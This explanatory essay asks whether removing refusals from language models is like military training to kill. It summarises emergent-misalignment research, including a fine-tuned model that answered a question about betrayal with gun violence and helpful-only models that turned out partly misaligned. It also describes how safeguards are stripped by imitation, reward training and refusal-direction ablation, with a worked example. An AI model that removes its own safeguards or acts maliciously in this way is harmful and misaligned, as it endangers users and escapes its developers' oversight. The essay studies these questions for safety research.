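# Removing refusals from language models and training soldiers to kill: does the comparison hold?

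## The two kinds of training and the question they raise

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer most requests but usually refuse some, such as those for bomb-making instructions. Developers train models to refuse, and anyone with enough access to a model can remove this behaviour through further training or by editing the model directly. Some people have respectable reasons for doing so. AI companies want to know how dangerous their models would be without safeguards, and armies want models that will discuss weapons.

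Some writers on war describe the training of soldiers in similar terms. They say that recruits arrive reluctant to kill, that the army trains them out of this reluctance, and that their new readiness to kill is confined to war, so veterans are no danger to their neighbours when they come home. Research on language models since 2025 seems to point the other way. Some models trained on a single narrow harmful task go on to behave badly in unrelated matters. If the same thing happens to a model that has lost its refusals, this account of soldiers is a poor guide to what an army or a company should expect. Nobody seems to have published this exact comparison, so anyone who wants to make it has to combine the separate literatures on training models and training soldiers.

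### How a language model comes to refuse

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, they feed a neural network an enormous quantity of text (books, news, computer code, forum arguments) and adjust it until it predicts well how a given passage continues. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda wants a reference from a former colleague, not knowing that he is after the same job. To write it, the network needs some representation of what each of them wants and knows. A network that predicts text well can therefore produce a great many characters, or personas, including both nurses and poisoners, since people write about both. Developers don't try to make the network refuse anything at this stage.

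The pretrained network can already act as a crude assistant. Given the opening of a dialogue between a user and a character labelled "Assistant", it will write the Assistant's next line much as it would write Linda's. In the second stage, post-training, developers use such dialogues to adjust the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that helpful and accurate replies become more likely and harmful ones less likely. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter companion to the piece by Marks and colleagues, describes this as refining a character the network could already play. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is unsure how complete that account is.

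Refusal, which here means declining to answer a request that the model treats as harmful, comes mainly from post-training. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from deflection, where the model offers generalities or changes the subject, and from cases where the model lacks the information. A model can treat a request as harmful even when the person asking has every right to an answer. FitzGerald and his co-authors work at EdgeRunner AI, a company that makes language models for soldiers. They had US Army veterans write 221 questions of the kind that soldiers ask, and put them to 31 public models. DeepSeek R1 answered the most, at two thirds, while GPT-5 Nano answered 1.5%. The veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse, and the company has a product of its own, so the figures do not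 represent ordinary military queries. They do show why a military customer might want refusals removed.

### What fine-tuning changes, and how it can spread

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already been trained, using a chosen set of examples. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) gives the example of a hospital that might want a model to look for diagnostic markers in radiology scans. The sets are tiny compared with the text used in pretraining. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained models on 5,400 examples of code in 43 rounds of adjustment.

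Each example pairs a prompt with the answer the trainer wants, and each round adjusts the parameters slightly to make such answers more likely. The examples specify what the model should do with similar prompts, but what it does with other prompts depends on how the network generalises. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work in which even harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by about 6.5%. Anti-refusal training is also fine-tuning, using examples that pair harmful requests with answers that comply.

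Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on one narrow task behaves harmfully on unrelated matters. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated an experiment that Jan Betley and colleagues first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned one copy of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1 to write code with security holes and another to write sound code, then had each complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. The copy trained on sound code wrote "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code wrote that it would "track them down and confront them with a gun".

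The definition needs to be more precise, because fine-tuning can make a model worse in several ways. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) requires that both the prompt and the bad content fall outside the subject of the fine-tuning, and that the model's behaviour has changed rather than its competence declined. A model that learns to give bad medical advice and then gives more of it does not qualify. A model that has only become less likely to refuse does not qualify either, and the paper treats this as a related but distinct failure. Removing refusals produces that failure on purpose, and the dispute is over whether it also causes other changes.

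The loss of refusals and misalignment are harder to separate in measurement. Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark of eight behaviours, and on four of them, including dangerous content and toxic language, declining is one of the good answers. A model that had lost only its refusals could therefore look worse on all four. This is one reason to report refusal rates alongside the misalignment scores, as Domingues and colleagues do.

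Emergent misalignment is also inconsistent. Of the 12 open models (models whose parameters anyone can download) that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on insecure code, only two, both very large, showed the effect in both training runs. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, whose nonprofit Truthful AI took part in the original discovery, says that other narrow training sets do affect weaker models. He adds that an affected model will answer the same question well one time and badly the next. So the finding to compare with the military case is only that narrow harmful fine-tuning can sometimes cause broader bad behavior in some models.

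### A soldier's reluctance to kill

The military literature starts from the claim that most people, even when armed and in danger, strongly resist killing another human being. The army historian S. L. A. Marshall and, later, the psychologist and former officer Dave Grossman made this claim famous, though other historians dispute Marshall's evidence. On this account, armies train the reluctance away by making practice resemble combat until firing becomes close to automatic, and by spreading responsibility for the killing across the unit and the chain of command. In *A Moral Justification for Killing in War* (2010), Kilner, a US Army officer at West Point, writes that leaders like him recruit young Americans to kill, train them for it, order them to do it and commend them afterwards. His earlier essay, *Military Leaders' Obligation to Justify Killing in War to their Soldiers* (2005), argues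 that current methods make soldiers effective killers but leave them open to psychological trauma from guilt, and that leaders therefore owe them an explanation of whom they may kill and why. The training targets hesitation in battle but leaves in place the belief that killing is ordinarily wrong, which would explain the guilt.

A trained behaviour is context-bound when it appears only in the setting the training was for. The reassuring view of military training is that soldiers' readiness to kill is context-bound.

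### The two side by side

| | Language model | Soldier |
|---|---|---|
| What the inhibition blocks | Answering requests that the model treats as harmful | Killing another person |
| Where it came from | Mainly post-training by the developer | Upbringing and society; on some accounts, human nature |
| How trainers remove it | Fine-tuning on answers that comply, or an edit to the parameters | Realistic drill, orders, shared responsibility |
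| Who authorises the removal | The developer, a customer, or anyone with a copy of an open model | The state, through its officers |
| What should stay intact | Skill at other tasks, and good conduct in them | Restraint outside war and towards people whom soldiers may not kill |

Some rows match better than others. A soldier's reluctance to kill develops over a lifetime before joining the army. A model's refusals are added late, and whoever removes them is undoing one round of training with another. It isn't obvious that this can be done without affecting the rest of the Assistant's good behaviour, which post-training also shaped, though one might expect refusals to be easier to remove cleanly because they were added late.

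The two kinds of training also differ in authorisation. A recruit knows who has given permission, for what, and against whom. A model in fine-tuning has only the examples, so permission plays no part in what it learns unless someone writes it into them. Anthropic offers the nearest human parallel in the literature on models, the difference between a child who learns to bully and a child who learns to play a bully in a school play. It uses the comparison to explain an experiment in which a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks became broadly malicious, whereas a model whose trainers had explicitly asked it to cheat did not. The soldier is like the child in the play in that someone in charge has asked for the behaviour, but the resemblance fails badly in another respect because the soldier really kills people.

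The comparison also depends on what "intact" means. FitzGerald and colleagues removed refusals from their company's own military model by refusal-direction ablation, an edit to the parameters that needs no new training examples. The share of questions answered rose by 66.5 percentage points, and performance on other military tasks fell by 2% on average. They checked for wider damage with tests of school science, mathematics, instruction-following and common misconceptions, which measure skill and accuracy. A model could do well on all of them and still respond to a question about betrayal with gun violence. Kilner is concerned with moral judgement, and would consider training to have failed if a soldier shot superbly but no longer cared whom he shot.

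### The contradiction and its possible answers

Three claims are in play:

1. Military training removes an inhibition against doing harm, and the readiness that it creates is context-bound.
2. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow harmful task can create harmful behaviour that is not context-bound.
3. The two are the same kind of training in whatever respects decide how far a lesson spreads.

Any two of these claims can be true together, but not all three. Either soldiers do not stay within their context, or models do, or the comparison fails. Drawing a conclusion about refusals also requires the premise that teaching a model to comply with harmful requests is a narrow harmful task of the kind whose effects spread.

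Perhaps both descriptions are accurate, and people and networks generalise differently. That would not be very surprising, since a recruit arrives knowing what a war is and what a home is, while a network in fine-tuning gets a few thousand examples with no explanation. If they do generalise differently, a developer can learn nothing about models from the good behaviour of veterans.

Another possibility is that the effects of removing refusals don't spread to a model's other behaviour. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes emergent misalignment as the result of training on wrong answers in a narrow area. The insecure code was wrong in that sense, because the user wanted working software and got a hidden flaw. A model that explains how to build a bomb to someone who has asked is doing something dangerous, but it isn't deceiving that person.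 Quanta Magazine reports a comparison that favours this explanation. Models trained on insecure code gave malicious replies to innocuous questions much more often than models fine-tuned not to refuse.

Some of the evidence points the other way. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Evans describes helpful-only models, which AI companies train to comply with every request and keep for internal use. Some of Anthropic's were themselves somewhat misaligned, which the company had not intended. Schreiber and Goldstein also warn that a defence ministry which fine-tunes a model to stop excessive refusals could end up with one that deceives its users and sabotages systems. This is the closest anyone has come to connecting armies, refusals and emergent misalignment. But they trained the models in their experiments on insecure code and medical material, so they are assuming that training a model to refuse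 less can have this effect.

Models might also be capable of context-bound harm. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on recipes that contained poison only when the dish was fish. One of these models gave no bad answers to a standard set of ordinary questions. When told that the user was bored on a fishing trip, it gave a bad answer 8.7% of the time. The context limited when the harm appeared, but the harm went beyond poisoned recipes. An army would not call its training a success if its soldiers behaved well at home but became capable of any crime at the front.

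Evans suggests, as a partial explanation, that a network fits its fine-tuning examples with a character that is plausible given its pretraining text. That text would contain very few assistants who are malicious when writing Python and kind about everything else, he argues, and more who are bad in general. If he is right, we should expect the opposite for soldiers. Men who kill in war and are gentle with their children are common in novels and memoirs, so they presumably appear often in pretraining text. A model whose fine-tuning pointed clearly to that character might limit its harm to war.

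Finally, soldiers may be less context-bound than this picture suggests, but this is harder to test in soldiers than in models. Schreiber and Goldstein could train one copy of a model on sound code and another on insecure code, then ask both the same question. Researchers can't copy a recruit, so they have to compare veterans with civilians or with other veterans. These groups differ in who enlisted, who saw combat and what they came home to, as well as in whether they were trained to kill.

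## The view that soldiers learn to kill only in war

Dave Grossman, who spent almost 25 years in the US Army and calls his subject "killology", did much to popularize the view that soldiers learn to kill only in war. He holds that people have an inborn resistance to killing one another, that modern training overcomes it, and that soldiers trained this way are no more likely than other people to commit violent crimes. The first two claims rest largely on figures from S. L. A. Marshall's interviews with American infantrymen, and historians have argued since the 1980s about whether Marshall ever had the data.

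### The riflemen who did not fire

Marshall, a newspaperman before the Second World War, reported in *Men Against Fire* (1947) that, on average, no more than 15 percent of the men in an engagement had fired at the enemy with any weapon. Even in the most aggressive companies, the share was only one in four. He called this share the ratio of fire. American Heritage's *The Secret of the Soldiers Who Didn’t Shoot* recounts his explanations, which were not very consistent. In his account, some men were afraid, and some were content to let a few forceful comrades do the work. Others had learned to fear aggression so deeply that they held their fire without knowing why.

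In *Trained to Kill* (1998), Grossman accepts the figures and explains the reluctance as biological. He argues that a frightened person stops thinking with the forebrain and relies on the midbrain, which works much like a dog's. He says the midbrain contains a resistance to killing one's own kind that nearly all animals share, and that only sociopaths lack it. His examples include rattlesnakes, which wrestle each other instead of biting, and piranhas, which fight each other with flicks of the tail. If he is right, lectures on duty won't do much for a terrified rifleman, and an army needs a technique that works on frightened animals.

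Grossman thinks the US Army found a way to train soldiers to kill before they went to war. His *Aggression and Violence*, an entry in *The Oxford Companion to American Military History* (1999), gives the numbers that made the theory famous. In the Second World War, 15 to 20 percent of riflemen fired at an exposed enemy. After the army changed its training, the share rose to about 55 percent in Korea and about 95 percent in Vietnam. Grossman adds that machine-gun crews had almost always fired, and that riflemen fired much more when a leader stood nearby and demanded it.

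### From bull's-eyes to targets that fall

Grossman, in *Defeating the Enemy's Will*, describes how rifle training changed. Recruits in the Second World War shot at a bull's-eye on a grassy field. After a series of shots, someone checked the target and told them where they had hit. This taught them to aim, but a bull's-eye looks nothing like a man and doesn't appear without warning.

The later range uses operant conditioning, which shapes a behaviour by rewarding or punishing it in the presence of a cue. The recruit stands in a foxhole in full combat equipment. A man-shaped target, the cue, pops up in front of him, and he has a split second to shoot it. If he hits it, the target drops at once, so he knows he has succeeded. His hits also count towards a marksmanship badge, which may bring public praise or a three-day pass. He repeats this hundreds of times. According to Grossman, West Point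 teaches its psychology students about the range as a classic example of conditioning.

The repetition is meant to make soldiers respond as trained even when they are afraid. Grossman compares the firing range to school fire drills and to a flight simulator, where a pilot practises the reaction to each warning light until he can do it in a plane that is going down. Oddly, neither comparison involves an inhibition. Pilots need the drill because frightened people forget what to do, not because they are reluctant to save their aircraft.

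Grossman also describes boot camp as an assault on the recruit's existing values. Instructors shave his head, scream at him and exhaust him until he accepts violence and death as a way of life. The drill sergeant serves as a model of aggression for him to copy. Soldiers find it easier, too, to kill people they feel distant from. That distance may come from differences of race or culture, a belief in their own moral superiority, a lifetime of regarding some class of people as less than human, or looking at the victim through a thermal sight.

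The most extreme practice Grossman describes comes from the Japanese army early in the Second World War. A few soldiers bayoneted bound Chinese prisoners while many others watched and cheered. Officers then treated the spectators to sake, an unusually good meal and so-called comfort girls, so that they would associate killing with pleasure. This is classical conditioning, which Pavlov used to make dogs salivate at a bell. Grossman says that modern American training contains very few examples of it.

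Boot camp as Grossman describes it would change far more than a reflex. A recruit who came to accept violence as a way of life would have no obvious reason to stop accepting it when he was discharged. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that veterans are not dangerous, unless something else restrains them.

### Discipline as the safeguard

In *Aggression and Violence*, Grossman states that a soldier who has gone through modern conditioning is statistically no more likely to commit violent crime than a nonveteran of the same age, and that the key safeguard appears to be the discipline he absorbs along with the conditioning. The comparison with language models depends on this claim, because it makes the soldier an example of someone who learns a harmful skill but uses it only where intended.

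He cites no study for the claim about crime. The entry ends with a short bibliography, half of it his own books, but he doesn't connect the claim to anything in it, and he gives no offending rate for veterans or for anyone else. He also doesn't show that discipline accounts for the result. Later researchers have checked the claim about crime against criminal records. Testing the claim about discipline would require comparing soldiers who had both the conditioning and the discipline with people who had only the conditioning.

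Grossman believes that such people exist. He wrote *Trained to Kill* after two boys shot four girls and a teacher dead at a school in his home town of Jonesboro, Arkansas. In it he argues that point-and-shoot video games give children a soldier's conditioning without the safeguards. Grossman also describes a young man in South Carolina who had spent hundreds of dollars on such games before he and a friend decided to rob a convenience store. When the clerk turned to look at him, the young man shot him between the eyes from about six feet. He said afterwards that it was a mistake, and Grossman, who was an expert witness at his murder trial, thinks he fired by reflex.

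On Grossman's own theory, then, the conditioning does spread. A habit learned in front of a screen can affect what someone does in a shop, and soldiers avoid this only because they also learn discipline, including when not to shoot. The theory therefore does not support the view that a readiness to kill, once trained for war, naturally stays there. Applied to models, the theory would predict that removing refusals is dangerous unless the developer also trains in some equivalent of discipline. However, Grossman's evidence that the conditioning spreads is weak. He relies on cases like this one, on research into violent television, and on assault rates that rose over several decades in which many other things also changed.

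Grossman also has a different explanation for the good conduct of soldiers. In *Defeating the Enemy's Will*, he cites a wartime study which found that about 2 percent of men could endure sustained combat without breaking down, and that these men tended towards "aggressive psychopathic personalities". He suspects that a small minority does most of the killing in any war. Some of this minority have no empathy, but others combine aggression with concern for other people. Borrowing an image from a veteran, he compares the second group to sheepdogs that would never turn on the flock. If this is right, an army's safety depends partly on whom it recruits and which of them do the killing. Someone removing refusals from a model has no similar range of temperaments to choose from.

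### What Marshall collected

Grossman's case for the power of conditioning depends on comparing soldiers' firing rates before and after it, and both rates came from Marshall. Spiller (1988), in *S. L. A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, looked for the source of the earlier, wartime rate. Roger Spiller was an insider, the deputy director of the Combat Studies Institute at the US Army's staff college. He found that Marshall had often hinted at having commanded infantry in combat, although his service record shows no such command. This damages Marshall's credibility but isn't evidence about how riflemen behaved.

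The findings about the interviews are more serious. American Heritage reports that the number of companies Marshall claimed to have interviewed went from about 400 in his book to 603 in his lectures and then to "something over 500" by 1957. He said each company took two to four days. Spiller calculated that, even on generous assumptions, Marshall would not have finished 400 companies until autumn 1946, more than a year after the war ended. John Westover, the assistant who was usually present, could not remember him ever asking about men who failed to fire. Nothing in Marshall's letters suggests that he was gathering statistics, and his surviving notebooks contain no calculations. Spiller concluded that the systematic data appeared to be "an invention".

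Harold Leinbaugh had commanded a rifle company in Europe, and his anger at Marshall prompted Spiller to set out his findings. Leinbaugh raised a further difficulty. When a division of 13,000 men attacked according to doctrine, only about 1,500 would be moving forward, because commanders at every level kept some units in reserve. Anyone who included the reserves in a count would find very few men firing, whatever they felt about killing.

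In *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire* (2003), John Whiteclay Chambers, who had edited the *Companion* in which Grossman's entry appeared, reports his interview with Frank Brennan, a retired history teacher. As a young lieutenant in Korea in 1953, Brennan had escorted Marshall to units just out of action. He remembered Marshall sitting in a bunker with about half a dozen tired enlisted men for an hour or two, asking where they had been and what they had seen, and occasionally making a note on a steno pad. Brennan thought this was an effective way to reconstruct a fight, but the men's firing of their weapons came up only incidentally. He recalled Marshall assuring him that the percentages in his book were supportable, but wasn't sure Marshall had ever given him a definite answer about whether he had tried to quantify them.

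Brennan's memories show how Marshall conducted interviews when someone else was in the room, and nobody could get a reliable percentage out of interviews like those. They can't establish how Marshall reached the original figure, because Brennan was speaking nearly fifty years later about two or three outings in a later war than the one *Men Against Fire* covers. Chambers concludes that the figure was "probably a guess".

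The figures for Korea and Vietnam are no more reliable. In *SLAM-FEST* (Ford, Engen and colleagues, 2021), a podcast from the US Army War College, the Canadian military historian Robert Engen points out that Marshall produced these as well, using the same kind of interview. The well-known rise from 15 to 95 percent therefore rests on Marshall's own estimates, both of the problem and of how well the army had fixed it on his advice. Some of Grossman's other numbers also seem to come from Marshall's estimates. Grossman writes that 75 to 80 percent of the shooting on modern battlefields results from conditioning, which matches the result of subtracting Marshall's Second World War figures from 95.

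It is also unclear how many of the men fighting in Korea in the winter of 1950–51 had ever trained on pop-up targets. Marshall's first round of interviews there, which produced the finding that more than half the men were firing, ran from December 1950 to April 1951, and Grossman says only that pop-up targets "eventually" replaced the older kind. According to Chambers's summary, Jordan (2002) accepts the Korean figures but attributes the rise to smaller squads and additional automatic weapons.

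### If the figures were right

Even accurate figures from Marshall would not have shown a resistance to killing. Engen (2011), in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, notes that Marshall could have observed most soldiers in only one action each. Marshall could not have known whether the same men failed to fire every time or different men did on different days. Men also hold their fire for many reasons. They may be terrified, exhausted, unable to see anyone to shoot at, in an unspoken truce with the men opposite, or under orders not to fire.

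Trainers in the Canadian army wanted soldiers to hold their fire. A 1944 manual told instructors that accuracy mattered, not volume of fire. In 1943, Lieutenant-General Crerar had passed on a complaint from officers back from North Africa that troops always opened fire too soon, which gave away their position and wasted ammunition they would need later. By these standards, a rifleman who hadn't fired might have been a good soldier.

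Engen also searched Canadian records for signs that soldiers had failed to fire. Infantry officers had filled in several hundred questionnaires about their experience of battle, many of them shortly after coming out of the line. In the questionnaires Engen studied, no officer complained of too little shooting, and those who called the volume of rifle fire a problem usually meant there had been too much. British and Canadian technical staff visited more than 100 rifle companies between June 1944 and May 1945 to find out how men used their weapons, and they don't appear to have noticed any widespread failure to fire either. A large wartime survey in the American army found that inexperienced replacements were more likely to shoot before they could see a target than to freeze.

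Marshall had seen excessive shooting himself. At Makin Island in the Pacific in 1943, the first battle he studied, an engineer ran along the shore shouting that there were 150 Japanese in the trees. Men fired heavily at trees and bushes, and kept firing after the engineer admitted that he had seen no one and their officers ordered them to stop. According to Engen, Marshall wrote in his memoirs that he had chosen not to make an issue of the excessive shooting because he already believed that too little fire was the real problem.

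Marshall may still have noticed something in particular American companies. Some US Army reports from the war describe non-firing as a problem, and Engen concedes that the absence of such reports from British and Canadian records isn't positive evidence. Officers may have missed the men who hung back, or preferred not to mention them. But Marshall and Grossman claim to have found a universal human trait. If it kept four in five American riflemen from shooting, officers should have noticed it among Canadians fighting the same enemy with similar weapons.

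### Grossman's reply

Grossman knows that historians dispute Marshall's methods. He replies that the scientific response to a doubtful study is to replicate it, and *Aggression and Violence* asserts that "every available parallel, scholarly study" confirms the basic finding. This reply is unconvincing because the studies did not measure the same thing.

The evidence from nineteenth-century wars mostly shows bad shooting rather than a refusal to shoot. Ardant du Picq, a French officer who sent questionnaires to his colleagues in the 1860s, learned that many soldiers fired, but into the air. The historian Paddy Griffith estimated that a Napoleonic or American Civil War regiment at 30 yards usually hit only one or two men a minute, yet he also described regiments that shot uncontrollably until they ran out of ammunition. Grossman interprets such wild fire as "posturing", a display meant to scare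 the enemy off without killing him. He is right that the weapons could do better, since Prussian infantry in a peacetime trial hit a large target with 60 percent of their shots at 75 yards, but those men were not under fire.

A British defence study of 1986 has the same flaw. Researchers used laser weapons to estimate how many casualties units in more than 100 historical battles might have inflicted, and found that the real units had inflicted far fewer. They attributed the difference mainly to unwillingness to take part. But their test subjects weren't killing anyone or in danger of being killed, so the trials can't show whether the real soldiers held back from reluctance to kill or from fear of being killed.

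Grossman's most striking evidence is the 27,574 muskets left on the field at Gettysburg. About 24,000 were loaded, half of those more than once, and one held 23 rounds. He infers that thousands of men only pretended to fire. Some may have, but a terrified man could also have reloaded his musket because he didn't notice in the noise that it had misfired.

Some of Grossman's other sources are not independent of Marshall. He relies on the British historians John Keegan and Richard Holmes for accounts of ineffective fire, but American Heritage found that both had repeated Marshall's ratio in their own books with no other source for it. Holmes did gather new testimony after the Falklands War of 1982. British soldiers told him that they had seen Argentines fail to fire but had not seen this on their own side. This is the closest thing on the list to a real parallel, but it rests on soldiers' impressions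 of the enemy they had defeated.

The biological evidence doesn't support the theory either. Jane Goodall recorded one band of chimpanzees exterminating another between 1974 and 1977, and lions and wolves also kill their own kind. Grossman says that restraint keeps a species from destroying itself, but natural selection favours individuals and their close relatives, not the species as a whole. Restraint might well evolve where a fight to the death would cripple the winner, but such restraint would offer little protection to a victim who couldn't fight back. Engen considers an inborn resistance to killing extremely difficult to prove, since the evidence for it is indirect and usually ambiguous.

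An experiment that Grossman cites is also a problem for his argument. In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram found that 65 percent of his subjects obeyed instructions to give a stranger what they believed were lethal electric shocks. Grossman uses this to show how authority helps people overcome their resistance. But if a man in a lab coat can overcome it in a single session, with no conditioning, it is hard to see why armies would have needed hundreds of repetitions on a special range.

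### What is left of the comparison

Realistic training may still have changed what soldiers do. A man who has practised spotting a human shape and firing at once should cope better when frightened and confused, for the same reason that the pilot does. In *SLAM-FEST*, Matthew Ford, who studies the history of small arms, makes a limited defence of Marshall along these lines. He argues that engineers already knew that soldiers shot badly, and that Marshall's slogan helped them overcome resistance from an infantry establishment that prided itself on its marksmanship. Infantry fire could have had a practical problem and a practical remedy even if soldiers had no instinct against killing. Even Grossman admits that the killing rate may not have risen with the firing rate, because much of the extra fire may be posturing.

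Grossman was also right that killing troubles people. He interviewed a veteran of Bastogne who talked freely about the war but wept when he came to the one time he was sure he had killed someone. The writer William Manchester remembered shooting a Japanese soldier, whispering an apology and vomiting over himself. Their distress, which resembles what psychologists now call moral injury, is evidence that they believed killing was wrong. But both men had killed, and their distress doesn't show that anything had been stopping them from pulling the trigger.

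Researchers can observe a language model's refusals directly. FitzGerald and colleagues could put questions to their military model before and after they edited it, and count the answers. For soldiers, there is no reliable count from before the training changed, so there is no good evidence that the new training removed anything. Marshall's original idea that soldiers learned their reluctance in childhood matches a model's refusals better than Grossman's idea that it is an instinct, since a model also acquires its refusals by training. But the argument that this learned reluctance kept riflemen from firing depends on the same missing interviews.

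Two claims therefore need to be assessed separately: that military training removes an inhibition, and that the resulting readiness to kill is limited to certain contexts. The first has not been established. The second may be true, and research on veterans can test it. If veterans turn out to be as peaceful as their neighbours, that would show that people can acquire a violent skill without becoming violent in general. It would be much weaker evidence of the effects of removing an inhibition, which is what anti-refusal training does to a model.

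## The view that refusals can be removed and the rest left alone

Researchers can remove an inhibition from a language model and measure what else changes, which they can't do with a soldier. Some have found that very little does. Their results support the view that a model learns about harm, and about right and wrong, while predicting text in pretraining, and that post-training then adds a thin layer of refusal. If so, removing the refusals should leave the rest of the model intact, and an army could have a model that discusses ambushes freely and otherwise behaves like any other assistant.

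Good evidence supports this view, although most of it comes from small open models. The view also fits some ways of removing refusals much better than others.

### Imitation, reward and ablation

The most familiar method is imitation, in which the trainer fine-tunes the model on answers that comply with harmful requests. The model may learn other traits of those answers besides compliance. If the answers are curt or badly reasoned, a model that imitates them well will be curt and reason badly.

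In training by reward, the model writes several answers to a harmful request, a grader scores them by how fully they comply, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The model isn't given an answer to copy, so it can keep its usual style and reasoning as long as it complies. This resembles Grossman's firing range, where the recruit takes his own shot and the target drops if he hits it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI used rewards to make a helpful-only version of its open model gpt-oss, to find out how much harm malicious users could do with it. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and the model's scores on hard science questions stayed about the same.

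In refusal-direction ablation, someone identifies a pattern in the model's internal activity that governs refusal and edits the parameters so that the pattern can't occur. This involves no training, and armies have no similar method for changing soldiers.

Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance*, applied all three methods to the same two models, each with seven or eight billion parameters. Every method made the models comply with harmful requests. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful, the altered Qwen models scored between 4.59 and 4.98 on two sets of these requests, compared with 1.04 and 1.60 for the original. But the models trained by imitation lost far more general ability than the others, and their internal changes were more widespread. Two models that comply equally readily may therefore differ greatly in other ways, and evidence that ablation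 leaves the rest of a model alone doesn't show that imitation does too.

### Refusal as a direction

The clearest support for the separable-layer view comes from ablation, which is easiest to understand as geometry. As a model processes text, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long, for every word or part of a word. This list, called an activation, can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Many researchers think that networks represent concepts as directions in this space.

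In 2024, refusal appeared to depend on a single direction in a model's activations. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared activations on harmful and harmless requests in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one direction that largely determined whether it refused. Erasing the direction made the models comply with many harmful requests that they had previously refused. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests, and one declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The paper describes erasing the direction as a method that "surgically disables refusal with minimal effect on other capabilities".

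Two dimensions are enough to show what erasing a direction means. Let the refusal direction be r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and let the activation be x = (2, 1). To find how much of x lies along r, multiply the matching numbers and add the results:

r · x = (0.6 × 2) + (0.8 × 1) = 2.0

The part of x that lies along r is therefore 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting it gives the new activation:

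x′ = x − (r · x) r = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6)

This has no component along r, since (0.6 × 0.8) + (0.8 × −0.6) = 0. The part of the activation at right angles to r is still there. In a space with thousands of dimensions, that is nearly everything, so a model could plausibly lose its refusals and keep the rest.

But removing that direction also removes any other information the model represented along it. Another activation, (3.8, 3.4), has a component of 5.0 along r. Subtracting that component also leaves (0.8, −0.6), so two activations that used to be different are now the same. The model can no longer use the difference between 2.0 and 5.0, which may have served only to decide whether to refuse, or may also have helped it tell a rumour from an established fact.

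Arditi and colleagues found signs of a loss like this. Their edited models did about as well as before on general knowledge, science and mathematics, but consistently did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The drop was between 1 and 3.5 points for the largest model in each family. The researchers suggest that the test's questions, on subjects such as conspiracy theories and stereotypes, are close to what models refuse to answer.

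Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions that remove refusals while changing the answers to harmless requests as little as possible. Their directions reduced the drop in TruthfulQA scores by 40% on average. Gemma 2 9B, for example, scored 61.1 before any edit, 52.8 after the older kind of edit and 56.7 after theirs. Some of the drop had therefore come from an imprecise choice of direction rather than from the loss of refusals itself. It isn't clear whether an even better direction would eliminate the rest.

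Arditi and colleagues also conceded that they didn't know what their direction meant. They named it for its effect, but it might represent harm or danger. A model that has stopped declining dangerous requests may still be able to warn users about them, but only if it can recognise the danger, and removing the direction may take that ability away.

### Recognising harm and refusing

Later work suggests that models represent harmfulness and refusal partly separately. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined the activations of three small chat models at two points in the prompt. At the end of the user's request, the activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. Even when the model was about to accept a harmful request, its activations resembled those for other harmful requests. A few formatting tokens later, just before the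 answer began, the activations grouped mainly by whether the model was about to refuse.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the two signals differently, which grouping alone doesn't show. They gave a model a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and told it to reply "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. A push towards refusing should favour "No", which is how a refusal might begin, while a push towards seeing harm should favour "Certainly". Pushing the activations along the harm direction turned "No" into "Certainly", and pushing them along the refusal direction generally left "No" in place. Pushing against the refusal direction didn't change the model's answer that harmful requests could cause harm.

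The two directions had little in common geometrically. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles, averaged about 0.1 on Llama 2. But the signals are still connected. When Zhao and colleagues pushed harmless requests along the harm direction, Llama 3 refused up to 94% of them, as one would expect if recognising harm normally leads to refusing.

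*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a similar separation in a model that handles English and several Indian languages. The middle layers, where differences between languages have largely faded, carry a weak signal of harm. The change that accompanies refusal becomes large only in the late layers, and it is nearly at right angles to the harm signal throughout. This would explain why the model can detect harm in all its languages but refuse more reliably in some than in others.

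The strongest recent case that refusal is separable from the rest of a model comes from *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026). The developers of OLMo-3 publish versions of the model from different stages of training, so Reblitz-Richardson could see when its representation of moral content and its refusal direction appeared. The representation of moral content formed in pretraining. Its similarity to the fully trained version was 0.87 after 1,000 steps and 0.999 by the end of pretraining. Post-training then rotated this representation by about 40 degrees but did not rebuild it. The refusal direction had a similarity of only 0.155 to its closest precursor in the pretrained model, so post-training had built most of it.

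Reblitz-Richardson then removed the refusal direction from OLMo-3. Refusals fell from 25% to zero, while the score for moral judgement hardly changed (0.73 against 0.75). A further experiment suggested that this was because the decision to refuse depended on a narrow signal of harm, and about three quarters of what drove the decision lay outside the model's representation of moral content.

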